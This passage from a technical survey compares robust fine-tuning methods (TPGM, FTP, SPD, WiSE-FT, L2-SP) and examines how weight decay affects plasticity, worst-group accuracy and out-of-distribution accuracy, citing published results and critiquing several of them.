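Gouk and colleagues shared one radius between all layers. Separate radii are more flexible, but nobody could tune them by trial and error. ViT-Base, a common image transformer, has 154 groups of weights, so even two candidate radii per group give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, therefore train the radii along with the weights. Their method, TPGM, repeats four steps:

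1. Take an ordinary optimizer step on a batch of training data.
2. Hold the new weights fixed, project them with the current radii, and compute the loss on held-out validation data.
3. Change each radius in the direction that lowers this validation loss.
4. Project the weights with the new radii.

When a layer's weights are on the surface of their ball, they equal θ0 + γu, where γ is the ball's radius and u is a unit vector. The derivative of the validation loss with respect to γ is g·u, where g is the gradient of that loss with respect to those weights. If moving farther along u would lower the loss, the radius grows. All radii start close to zero, so every layer begins almost frozen.

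The paper supports this design with a bound for a linear model. Let α be the fraction of the update that survives projection, and ε the distance from the pretrained weights to the ideal ones. The expected error is at most

(1 − α)ετ + (ε + α‖θ − θ0‖)τ⊥,

where τ and τ⊥ measure how much of a typical input lies inside and outside the span of the training examples. Raising α lowers the first term and raises the second, so good pretrained weights (small ε) call for a tight limit.

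This argument is limited because the validation data come from the fine-tuning distribution. They can reveal directions that the training sample missed, but not directions that never occur in that distribution. A radius learned on photographs therefore helps prevent overfitting to photographs, and may improve results on sketches only as a side effect.

TPGM's extra loop is also slow. In one setting it took 1.07 seconds per step, against 0.58 for ordinary fine-tuning. Tian, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning*, cut this to 0.68 seconds with FTP, which needs no validation data. FTP reuses the gradient from the next training batch to update the radius. It limits Gouk and colleagues' row-sum distance to γ, and the derivative for γ is

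Σ gᵢ·(w̃ᵢ − wᵢ⁰)/‖w̃ᵢ − wᵢ⁰‖₁,

where the sum runs over the rows, wᵢ⁰ is a pretrained row, w̃ᵢ the same row before projection, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. For a single linear layer with no change to its added constants, the row limit means that no output can differ from its pretrained value by more than γ times the largest input coordinate. A setting κ between 0 and 1 weakens any gradient that would shrink a radius, and with κ = 0 the radii can only grow. After the first pass through the data, FTP computes its signal on examples the model has already trained on. It therefore measures mainly whether successive batches agree.

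Both papers fine-tuned networks on DomainNet's photographs and tested them on its sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. One network had been pretrained on CLIP's captioned images and the other on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | CLIP network, ID / OOD (%) | ImageNet network, ID / OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 80.9 / 34.2 | 82.0 / 34.5 |
| L2-SP | 82.1 / 38.3 | 81.5 / 36.2 |
| One fixed radius for all layers | 77.2 / 28.2 | 81.9 / 36.5 |
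| LP-FT | 80.8 / 36.8 | 82.9 / 36.8 |
| TPGM | 83.6 / 39.7 | 82.7 / 36.9 |
| FTP | 84.2 / 39.9 | 82.2 / 37.6 |

With the CLIP network, plain L2-SP gives about 70% of FTP's OOD gain over ordinary fine-tuning, and learned radii add less than two points more. The single fixed radius, which did best in Gouk and colleagues' own tests, lost six points OOD on one network in this comparison and gained two on the other. Tian and colleagues report that it was very sensitive to tuning.

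TPGM's advantage was much larger with only a tenth of the training photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 57.4% ID and 19.1% OOD, L2-SP 61.4% and 23.0%, and TPGM 73.2% and 30.4%. But training only the network's normalization layers did nearly as well, at 71.0% and 30.0%, and required no learned radii.

The radii were consistently small for layers near the input and large for layers near the output. This fits the common view that early layers detect edges and textures useful for any picture, while later layers are specific to a task. All the radii shrank when there was less data.

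The FTP paper also reports a forgetting test, in which a model learned ten groups of ImageNet-R classes one after another. FTP reached 76.1% final accuracy with a forgetting score of 2.3. An ordinary L2 penalty reached the same accuracy with less forgetting (1.7), so learned radii alone brought no advantage in this test. FTP combined with elastic weight consolidation did better than both, with 77.3% accuracy and a forgetting score of 1.5.

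### Selective Projection Decay

The 2024 paper in which Tian and colleagues reconsider weight decay keeps the gradient signal behind these radii but drops the radii themselves. Selective Projection Decay (SPD) handles each layer separately. Adam takes its ordinary step from θ to θ̃, and SPD computes

c = −g·(θ − θ0),

where g is the current gradient for that layer. The value of c is positive when the current batch's loss falls in the direction the layer has already moved. It is negative when the loss falls on the way back towards θ0. If c is positive, the step stands. If c is negative, SPD applies

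θ ← θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ0).

The deviation ratio r is the share of a layer's new deviation that the latest step added. It equals max(0, d̃ − d)/d̃, where d is the deviation before the step and d̃ the deviation after. If a step increases the deviation from 0.50 to 0.52, r is about 0.038. Setting λ = 1 then returns the deviation to 0.50, and λ = 2 reduces it to 0.48. Because λ = 1 cancels the growth in deviation whatever the layer's size or the learning rate, λ is much easier to set than L2-SP's coefficient.

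A layer can move away from θ0 even while its gradient points back. In most such cases, this happens because Adam's running average of gradients keeps the layer moving in the old direction after the newest gradient has turned. With plain gradient descent and small steps, a negative c would usually mean that the deviation was already shrinking, so r would be zero and the penalty would do nothing.

The condition comes from treating L2-SP's strength, λ, as a trainable parameter. The derivative of the next batch's loss with respect to λ is −η·g·(θ̃ − θ0), where η is the learning rate. If this is negative, a stronger penalty would have lowered the loss. SPD uses only the sign of the derivative, to switch the penalty on or off. At the start of training, the condition can also be read as a check on gradient noise, because θ − θ0 then consists of only a few steps. The dot product of two successive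 gradients estimates the squared length of the average gradient minus the variance between batches, so a negative c suggests that noise outweighs the common signal.

Either way, SPD holds back layers whose gradients conflict across training batches, and it uses no information about shifted inputs. In the two-weight example, with a single training input and small steps, every gradient points the same way, so SPD would never apply its penalty and training would end at the same weights as without one. A misleading cue that holds throughout the training data, such as a background that always accompanies one class, would not trigger the penalty either.

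#### The Clipart experiment

In the most informative comparison, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-Base model on DomainNet's clip art and varied the strength of L2-SP and SPD. They averaged OOD accuracy over photographs, sketches, paintings and quick line drawings.

| Method and strength λ | Deviation | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP, 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
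| L2-SP, 0.003 | 0.24 | 76.6 | 40.5 |
| L2-SP, 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| L2-SP, 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |
| SPD, 0.9 | 0.42 | 79.6 | 44.2 |
| SPD, 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| SPD, 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2 | 45.7 |

L2-SP reduced the deviation but did not improve OOD accuracy by more than half a point at any strength. With both models at a deviation of 0.34 from θ0, SPD beat L2-SP by 1.8 points ID and 4.2 points OOD, so which layers moved must have mattered more than how far the model moved in total. The paper emphasizes a correlation of −0.96 between OOD accuracy and deviation across the SPD runs and takes this as support for keeping deviation small, but the L2-SP runs are evidence against this. Similarly, in fine-tuning on photographs, L2-SP cut the deviation from 1.53 to 0.70, yet OOD accuracy fell from 39.3% to 37.3%.

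The collapse at λ = 0.1 probably came from a new output layer, since a model held close to CLIP should otherwise behave like CLIP. The paper does not state how it initialized the output layer or whether L2-SP penalized it. If the layer had come from CLIP's text encoder, an overwhelming penalty would have returned the original CLIP classifier, which scores 67.7% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes without any training. If the layer had been new but not penalized, the result should have resembled linear probing, which scores 78.3% on ImageNet. An accuracy of 27% on DomainNet's 345 classes fits neither case well, but it does fit an output layer that the penalty kept close to random starting values. The earlier TPGM and FTP experiments on DomainNet started from a random output layer.

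If so, the comparison was somewhat unfair to L2-SP, whose original version does not pull a new output layer towards its starting values. SPD would mostly leave a new layer alone, since early gradients for it tend to agree. The drop in ID accuracy at λ = 0.01 may therefore come partly from the output layer too. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole gap at a deviation of 0.34, where L2-SP had lost only one point of ID accuracy. Running L2-SP with the output layer exempt would show how much the layer contributes.

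The strengths in the table also don't match the published update rule, which multiplies λ by the learning rate. With the stated learning rate of 0.00002 and λ = 0.01, the pull towards θ0 would take about 5 million steps to have much effect. Thirty passes through one part of DomainNet take far fewer steps at any usual batch size, so the runs presumably used a stronger pull than the formula gives.

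#### Where plain L2-SP did well

Uniform L2-SP gave most of the benefit on another task, segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. The researchers fine-tuned on clean pictures from the PASCAL-Context dataset and tested on pictures with fog, blur, noise or altered brightness. The usual score for segmentation is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over classes.

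| Method | Clean score | Mean score under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 66.0 | 44.0 |
| One fixed radius for all layers | 66.2 | 43.6 |
| Training only the bias terms | 70.3 | 52.6 |
| Small inserted modules (adapters) | 71.9 | 56.5 |
| L2-SP | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| TPGM | 72.6 | 57.0 |
| FTP | 73.8 | 58.5 |
| SPD | 74.3 | 60.1 |

L2-SP gained 12.7 points under corruption, and SPD's selectivity added another 3.4. Nearly every restriction helped here, even on clean images, which suggests that unrestricted training was doing damage. The model had a large, randomly initialized decoder on top of its pretrained layers, a setup in which Kumar and colleagues' account predicts feature distortion. On that account, holding the pretrained layers near θ0 while the decoder learns is useful even when the penalty is uniform.

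L2-SP's effect on OOD accuracy varies between experiments, so the Clipart result doesn't show how it performs in general. It improved OOD accuracy by four points on the CLIP network in the TPGM experiments and by nearly thirteen in segmentation, but did not improve it on CLIP ViT-Base. Tian and colleagues suggest that L2-SP combines poorly with the heavy regularization used for transformers, such as mixing pairs of training images and randomly skipping layers. That would explain the ViT-Base results, though they did not test it by removing those techniques.

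SPD's other results are broadly favourable. When CLIP was fine-tuned separately on each of DomainNet's six domains, SPD beat AdamW on OOD accuracy in all six cases and on ID accuracy in five. With LoRA adapters on the language model LLaMA-7B, SPD averaged 77.8% over eight commonsense benchmarks, compared with AdamW's 74.7%. However, the training data came from those same eight benchmarks, so this is an ID gain, and the AdamW figure comes from an earlier paper, not a matched baseline.

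### Averaging weights after training

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a simpler way to stay near θ0. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes with no distance limit to reach weights θ1 and then uses

θ = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1.

At α = 0 this is the pretrained model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. The method adds no computation to training or to running the model, and trying several values of α requires only one fine-tuning run.

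For a linear classifier, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs, because ((1 − α)W0 + αW1)x = (1 − α)W0x + αW1x. Wortsman and colleagues found that the gain in this case came largely from the two models making different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. In a deep network the equality does not hold, and averaging works only if the weights along the line between θ0 and θ1 also make a good model, a property called linear connectivity.

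The FTP and SPD papers together allow a comparison of methods on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-Base. The shifted test sets are a newly collected version of ImageNet, photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, and two sets of drawings and other renditions.

| Model | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 67.7 | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.7 | 47.0 |
| L2-SP | 83.4 | 46.1 |
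| FTP | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| SPD | 84.2 | 50.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 80.9 | 55.6 |
| WiSE-FT applied to an FTP model | 82.6 | 56.2 |
| WiSE-FT applied to an SPD model | 81.7 | 56.5 |

(The 47.0 for fine-tuning looks like an error in the papers, since the four accuracies they print for it average 45.95. L2-SP is therefore about level with fine-tuning, not a point behind it.)

WiSE-FT scored about seven points higher on the shifted tests than CLIP and almost nine points higher than the fine-tuned model. Closeness to θ0 alone cannot explain this, because θ0 scored only 48.6%. The averaged weights combined what the model learned about ImageNet's classes during fine-tuning with what CLIP had learned from other kinds of images.

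WiSE-FT's ID accuracy was 2.7 points lower than fine-tuning's, so on these figures neither WiSE-FT nor SPD beats the other on both measures. The comparison also favored WiSE-FT, because Tian and colleagues tried nine values of α and reported the one with the best average over all the test sets, including the shifted ones, but chose SPD's penalty strength using ID validation accuracy alone. Applying WiSE-FT to an SPD model gave better results on both measures than applying it to an ordinary fine-tuned one.

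In its ImageNet experiment, TPGM projected the weights only once, after training. Projecting a layer onto a ball around θ0 moves it along the line between θ1 and θ0, so this version of TPGM is WiSE-FT with a separate α for each layer. When Tian and colleagues strengthened TPGM until its ID accuracy was close to WiSE-FT's, it scored 82.4% ID and 51.4% OOD, against 82.1% and 50.7%. (These OOD averages leave out the newly collected ImageNet set, so they are lower than those in the table.) Choosing α layer by layer therefore added less than a point to either score here. It helped more at the high-ID end of the trade-off, where TPGM matched ordinary fine-tuning's 84.2% ID accuracy and still raised OOD accuracy from 40.6% to 48.6%.

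WiSE-FT needs a zero-shot model, one that can already do the task before fine-tuning. CLIP can, because its text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of an apple" into a vector for each class, and the classifier picks the class whose vector best matches the picture. Stacking these vectors gives an output layer, so θ0 is a complete classifier. If a network needs a new output layer, the initial weights of that layer are random, so there is nothing useful to average the fine-tuned ones with. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) avoids this problem by averaging a linear-probed model with an LP-FT model, both of which have trained output layers.

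Weight averaging can work poorly even when the zero-shot model is usable. In the TPGM experiments, averaging drastically reduced the accuracy of the CLIP ResNet-50, an older type of image network. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that after its fine-tuning method, the usual middle values of α were no longer close to the best. The paper suggests this happened because the weights had left the region of low loss around the pretrained model.

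### Visual question answering and an outside rerun

All the image results above date from 2024 or earlier. In 2025, Huang and colleagues compared several of the methods on their FRAMES-VQA benchmark. The team includes two of SPD's three authors, Huang and Kira, and the benchmark grew out of the team's work on directional gradient projection, another projection method for fine-tuning.

| Method (ID / OOD accuracy, %) | PaliGemma, LoRA | PaliGemma, all weights, 10% of the data | LLaVA, LoRA, 10% of the data |
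|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.4 / 37.2 | 54.4 / 37.2 | 3.3 / 2.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 86.3 / 62.6 | 95.8 / 49.3 | 72.5 / 49.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.4 / 53.5 | not reported | 60.5 / 32.0 |
| FTP | 81.8 / 62.2 | 95.4 / 53.7 | 68.0 / 47.7 |
| SPD | 87.4 / 63.6 | 95.8 / 53.4 | 73.6 / 51.3 |

With PaliGemma and LoRA, WiSE-FT was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the ID data and on all nine shifted datasets. Since fine-tuning had not reduced OOD accuracy, moving halfway back to θ0 discarded part of what the model had learned without recovering any accuracy. For LLaVA, the pretrained model used in the average scored 3.3%, so it was hardly usable as a zero-shot model. Huang and colleagues also mention that WiSE-FT requires linear connectivity, but they used only α = 0.5 for the main comparison, and a value nearer 1 would have lost less accuracy.

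SPD beat ordinary fine-tuning by about one point with LoRA on PaliGemma, but those figures are identical to the ones in the 2024 paper, so they do not count as a second test. In the new runs, SPD led by four points OOD when all the weights were trainable and by 1.7 points on LLaVA. When the models were fine-tuned on GQA, a different question dataset, SPD and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 54.0% on its shifted version. With LoRA on PaliGemma, FTP lost 4.5 points of ID accuracy even at κ = 0, its weakest setting, but it did best on the three most distant datasets, averaging 42.0% compared with 37.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 38.9% for SPD. The choice between FTP and SPD would depend on how far the expected inputs are from the training data.

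*LARGO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts learned limits inside LoRA, which forms its update by multiplying two matrices, A and B. LARGO learns two numbers per layer that set the sizes of A and B, and it starts both matrices from scaled-down copies of the main directions of the pretrained matrix. The team, which had no part in developing TPGM or FTP, reran both to compare them with LARGO on ViT-S, a small image transformer.

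| Method | DomainNet, ID / OOD (%) | ImageNet, ID / OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 73.7 / 33.4 | 76.5 / 33.7 |
| LoRA | 72.6 / 30.3 | 72.2 / 31.1 |
| TPGM | 72.4 / 32.8 | 71.0 / 30.5 |
| FTP | 70.0 / 28.5 | 76.5 / 34.8 |
| LARGO | 72.9 / 34.3 | 76.7 / 35.0 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on DomainNet, both TPGM and FTP had lower ID and OOD accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, the opposite of what the original papers reported. On ImageNet, FTP kept a small advantage but TPGM did not. These runs are weak evidence against the methods because Zhang and colleagues used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, gave FTP ten times the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning on DomainNet, and were proposing a competing method. Their linear probe also reached only 23.6% on ImageNet, which suggests either poor pretrained features or poorly tuned baselines. If the features were poor, keeping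 the model near θ0 would help little.

LARGO's own lead is no more secure. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.9 points OOD on DomainNet, though the paper reports its ID score as 72.9% in the table and 73.9% in the text. When the team trained on half the data with different starting sizes and initializations, LARGO's OOD accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 35.3%, so the choice of settings changed the result by more than the 0.9-point lead. On visual question answering, again with PaliGemma and LoRA, LARGO gained 1.7 points OOD over plain LoRA, while FTP matched LoRA's 40.8%. WiSE-FT lost only 0.6 points there, far less than in FRAMES-VQA, perhaps because a learning rate ten times lower had kept the fine-tuned weights closer to θ0. The comparison included neither SPD nor L2-SP, so it doesn't independently test the four-point gap in the Clipart experiment.

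## Weight decay during the original training

Weight decay has much more time to act in pretraining than in fine-tuning. In a short fine-tuning run with AdamW, it hardly shrinks the weights. But one of the language models discussed below was pretrained for about 100,000 steps, with a peak learning rate η of 0.0004 and a weight decay λ of 0.3. At those settings, weight decay needs 1/(ηλ), or about 8,300 steps, to act, and the run was about twelve times that long.

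Decay this strong could affect how easily the model later learns new tasks, how well it handles rare kinds of examples, and how much accuracy it loses under distribution shift. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a setting that improves one can damage another.

### Learning new tasks later

In research on repeated training, plasticity means a trained model's ability to learn new tasks from further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with different amounts of decay, fine-tuned them all in the same way, and compared the results. Most of the models trained on 20 tokens (word pieces) per weight, roughly the amount that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget, while one group trained on 140.

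| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Decay values tried | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B weights | 10 billion | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 billion | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 80 billion | 0, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5B | 30 billion | eleven, from 0 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5B | 210 billion | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

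The models were fine-tuned on twelve tasks: six on step-by-step reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, five on language understanding and common sense, and one on responding safely to harmful requests. Models pretrained with weight decay above the default of 0.1 did better after fine-tuning in all five groups, provided the decay was not so strong that it ruined pretraining. The paper shows the fine-tuned scores in charts, not tables, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

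The best values in the table are approximate. For the OLMo-2 models trained on 30 billion tokens, 1.0 was the largest value tried, so the best value could be higher. The 4B group contains only three models. In that group and in the 210-billion-token group, the model with the default decay came from an earlier project.

The best weight decay may have dropped from 1.0 to 0.3 with more data partly because the run was longer. At the peak learning rate η, the best OLMo-2 run on 30 billion tokens lasted about six times 1/(ηλ), where λ is the weight decay, and the best run on 210 billion tokens lasted twelve times its own 1/(ηλ). Keeping λ at 1.0 in the longer run would have raised that multiple to 40. Han and colleagues suggest that the best weight decay might fall further with more pretraining, which would matter for commercial models.

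### How a worse base model can end up better

The OLMo-2 models trained on 210 billion tokens had a validation loss of 2.609 at the default weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. The model with a decay of 1.0 therefore gave the correct next token about 9% less probability than the default model, on (geometric) average. Yet both models with extra decay did noticeably better than the default one after fine-tuning.

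Validation loss measures how well a model predicts new text like its pretraining data before fine-tuning changes its weights. Fine-tuned performance also depends on how much the model improves on the new task during fine-tuning. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to have better fine-tuned results, but each group had ten or fewer models, so removing a single model could noticeably change the correlation and even reverse its sign.

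Han and colleagues propose three reasons for the extra plasticity, one of which is that decay makes useful information easier to read from the representations. They trained linear classifiers on each layer's representations to recognize the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. More decay in pretraining generally made these classifiers more accurate at every layer, and models with more accurate classifiers tended to do better after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has less to learn if the right distinctions are already present in a simple form. This fits Kumar and colleagues' emphasis on the quality of pretrained features, although their experiments also concerned OOD accuracy.

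Decay also simplifies the attention layers, which compute a score xᵢᵀWxⱼ for each pair of tokens i and j. Here W is the product of two trained matrices, and decay shrinks those two matrices, not W itself. Suppose W stretches one direction by a factor s. The cheapest way to produce this stretch is for each matrix to contribute √s, and an L2 penalty on the pair is then (λ/2)(s + s) = λs. The total penalty is therefore proportional to the sum of W's stretch factors, its singular values. A penalty on their squares would barely affect small stretches, but a penalty on their sum pushes each one towards zero with the same force, so some directions disappear and the rank falls. (With AdamW the equivalence is only approximate.)

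Han and colleagues measured this as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved this share for W, while the default of 0.1 left W almost at full rank. A second product of matrices, which determines what information passes between tokens, stayed close to full rank even at 1.0. Above 1.0, its rank collapsed in the Llama-2 models and performance dropped. The researchers conjecture that moderate simplification prevents a model from fitting noise in its pretraining data.

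Their third explanation is reduced overfitting. In the OLMo-2 models trained on 30 billion tokens, the gap between validation loss and the finished model's loss on its training data shrank steadily as decay increased. A model that has memorized less of its old data may adapt to new data more easily. Han and colleagues acknowledge that all three explanations rest on correlations. The evidence that decay itself improves fine-tuning is stronger, because they varied decay directly.

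A simpler explanation is that the apparent gain in plasticity could come from a learning rate better suited to fine-tuning, because smaller weights raise the effective learning rate of normalized layers. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 would shrink those layers' weights about threefold if both pretraining runs lasted long enough for gradient steps and decay to balance.

One of Han and colleagues' checks suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They fine-tuned four OLMo-2 models on two reasoning datasets with three learning rates, three batch sizes and three values of fine-tuning decay, for 216 runs in total. The learning rates covered a sixfold range, more than enough to compensate for a threefold difference in weight length. Models with more pretraining decay did better even when each was judged at its own best settings. The result also held when the team pretrained OLMo-2 models at three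 different learning rates.

### Plasticity, forgetting and OOD accuracy

Han and colleagues measured improvement on the fine-tuned tasks, not out-of-distribution accuracy. Their mathematics models, for example, were trained on questions adapted from the training sets of two benchmarks and tested on the test sets of the same benchmarks. The safety test used 100 harmful prompts from a separate collection, but it measured how well the models had learned the safety training, not whether they kept an existing ability under shift.

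Han and colleagues tested for forgetting by measuring average accuracy on the five common-sense benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on reasoning. More plastic models tended to have higher accuracy on those benchmarks afterwards, but sometimes lost more of their original accuracy. A more plastic model might therefore suit users who care about final ability but not those who need behaviour to stay the same.

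Before fine-tuning, extra decay made little difference to scores on these benchmarks in the models trained on 20 tokens per weight. The paper's conclusion that decay does not seem to affect them is too broad. In the OLMo-2 models trained on 210 billion tokens, accuracy was 61% at a decay of 0.1, 60% at 0.3 (the value that worked best for fine-tuning) and 56% at 1.0, the highest value.

### Rare groups and strong L2 penalties

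A model can be accurate on average while failing on a small part of its data. To measure this, researchers divide the test examples into groups and report the lowest accuracy of any group, called worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), the groups are based on misleading cues in the training data. The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of birds pasted onto other backgrounds, usually with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a model that relies on the background gets most pictures right but misclassifies these waterbirds.

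Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, trains against such failures. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, but group DRO looks for the weights θ that minimize

max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss on group g. It needs group labels for the training data but not at test time.

This method can fail when a large network fits every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the worst group provides almost no further training signal, even if the network has only memorized its examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore increased the L2 penalty until the networks could no longer fit everything. They raised its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond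 men.

| Dataset and regularization | Ordinary training, average / worst group (%) | Group DRO, average / worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
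| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |

On CelebA, group DRO gained nothing with the standard penalty but more than 45 points with a stronger one. On Waterbirds, it gained 17 points with the standard penalty, which contradicts the paper's summary that the method brought no improvement there. The stronger penalty added another eight points.

Under ordinary training, a strong L2 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy substantially on Waterbirds and slightly on CelebA. It helped rare groups only when the training objective protected them. A network that cannot fit every example can misclassify all the waterbirds on land and lose only 1.2 points of average training accuracy. On CelebA, average test accuracy rose by a point as worst-group accuracy fell, so anyone tuning the penalty by average accuracy would have missed the harm.

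Stopping training early worked slightly better than the L2 penalty on both datasets, so small weights were not essential either. Sagawa and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. A stronger L2 penalty did not help on this task, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. The successful settings all prevent a perfect fit to the training data.

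All these networks were pretrained before Sagawa and colleagues trained them, so the results concern weight decay during fine-tuning. They show that decay can have large effects there too, if the penalty is thousands of times stronger than usual. The shift is also mild, because every group in the test data appears in the training data, including rare ones such as landbirds on water. Testing on sketches of birds would be a larger shift, because the networks would not have seen any in the training data.

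*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. Its nine groups are kinds of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision. Standard group DRO reduced accuracy on the main labels in the three smaller Llama models tested. STaR-DRO instead averages each group's loss over time and gives extra weight only to groups that stay harder than the rest.

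Fodeh and colleagues report that stronger regularization lowered the validation loss of all nine groups and narrowed their range from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. The spread fell by a third, from 0.12 to 0.08, although they call the reduction roughly twofold. Their summary of the result does not name weight decay as the regularizer, so the result is better evidence for regularization in general as a robustness setting than for weight decay in particular. They also measured loss on messages from the same hospital system, not accuracy on a new kind of input.

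### Staying on the line

If weight decay itself affects effective robustness, changing it should move a model off the fitted line between ID and OOD accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line*, as part of a study of about 3,000 trained models. They varied the weight decay of image networks trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.00001 to 100,000, along with depth, learning rate and momentum. They then tested the networks on a newly collected version of the dataset, on similar pictures from ImageNet and on pictures with simulated fog.

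The networks stayed on the same line in all three tests, with an R² above 0.99. So did networks trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years, and the R² was still above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst-scoring region of the world. Changing the decay could therefore raise or lower OOD accuracy, but by about as much as the change in ID accuracy predicted. Several settings varied together, so the experiment did not isolate decay, but a strong separate effect of decay should have scattered the points away from the line.

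This gives some reason to hope that the better fine-tuned scores in Han and colleagues' study would carry over to shifted inputs. But they did not test this, and language models may not follow the same lines as image classifiers.

Miller and colleagues found one clear exception, in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They fine-tuned ten kinds of network pretrained on ImageNet, then tested them on photographs from cameras absent from the training data. Networks with a decay of 0.001 or 0.01 tended to lie above the line for networks with no decay. But the networks with the best scores on both old and new cameras used no decay, so the higher effective robustness was no reason to use decay. For networks trained from scratch, the measurements were too noisy to show whether decay had an effect.

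The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can also break down. Among Miller and colleagues' networks with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%, so a good ID score is little help in predicting which decay setting will transfer. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can even make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. Tuning decay for the best ID accuracy would then tend to select a less robust model.

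These results mostly come from image networks that were standard in 2021, so they do not establish how weight decay affects the line for current language models or large image transformers. Han and colleagues list vision and multimodal models as future work for their own question.

### Noise and adversarial attacks

Miller and colleagues identify a shift against which, in theory, weight decay should help. Their model has two classes, with inputs normally distributed around opposite means, μ and −μ. If the original inputs vary more in some directions than others and the shift adds equal noise in every direction, L2 regularization improves OOD accuracy beyond what the line predicts.

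In an invented example, the first coordinate has mean ±1 and variance 1, and the second has mean ±0.2 and variance 0.01. The best linear classifier for this data gives the second coordinate 20 times the weight of the first, because the second varies much less. Its accuracy is 98.7%. If every coordinate then gains noise with variance 1, the second becomes almost useless and accuracy drops to 59.8%. If training instead minimizes the mean squared error plus λ‖θ‖² with λ = 1, the second coordinate gets only 0.40 times the weight of the first. ID accuracy falls to 86.0%, but accuracy under noise rises to 76.9%. The penalized classifier is the best linear one for the noisy data, because the penalty affects the solution exactly as added noise of variance λ would.

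The benefit depends on the kind of noise. In Miller and colleagues' experiments with real networks, the line fitted poorly (R² of 0.44) when they added equal noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 pictures. When the noise varied in the same way as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93. This supports their account of why the line sometimes fits poorly, but the experiments didn't test whether weight decay protects deep networks against noise.

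The same example is relevant to adversarial attacks. The smallest change to an input x that can flip a linear classifier's answer is the distance from x to the decision boundary, |θ·x|/‖θ‖. For an input at the centre of its class, this distance is 0.25 without the penalty and 1.00 with it. The penalty increased the distance by changing the balance between the weights, not by making them smaller overall.

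Adversarial training attacks the model's inputs during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. For a linear classifier with weights θ, labels y = ±1 and attacks of length up to ε, the worst attack reduces the score for the correct class from yθ·x to yθ·x − ε‖θ‖. The training objective therefore already includes a term that depends on the length of the weights, and weight decay adds another. A network may memorize the attacked training inputs if decay is too weak, and strong decay can prevent it from fitting them, so the amount of decay could plausibly matter more than in ordinary training.

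Only experiments can show how much this matters in deep networks, and none of those above varied weight decay during adversarial training. Miller and colleagues' results on natural shifts cannot answer the question, because they assume that the shift does not depend on the model when they argue for a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. An attacker chooses the change after inspecting the model, so two models with equal ID accuracy can differ widely in their accuracy under attack.

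## What a low-rank adapter restricts

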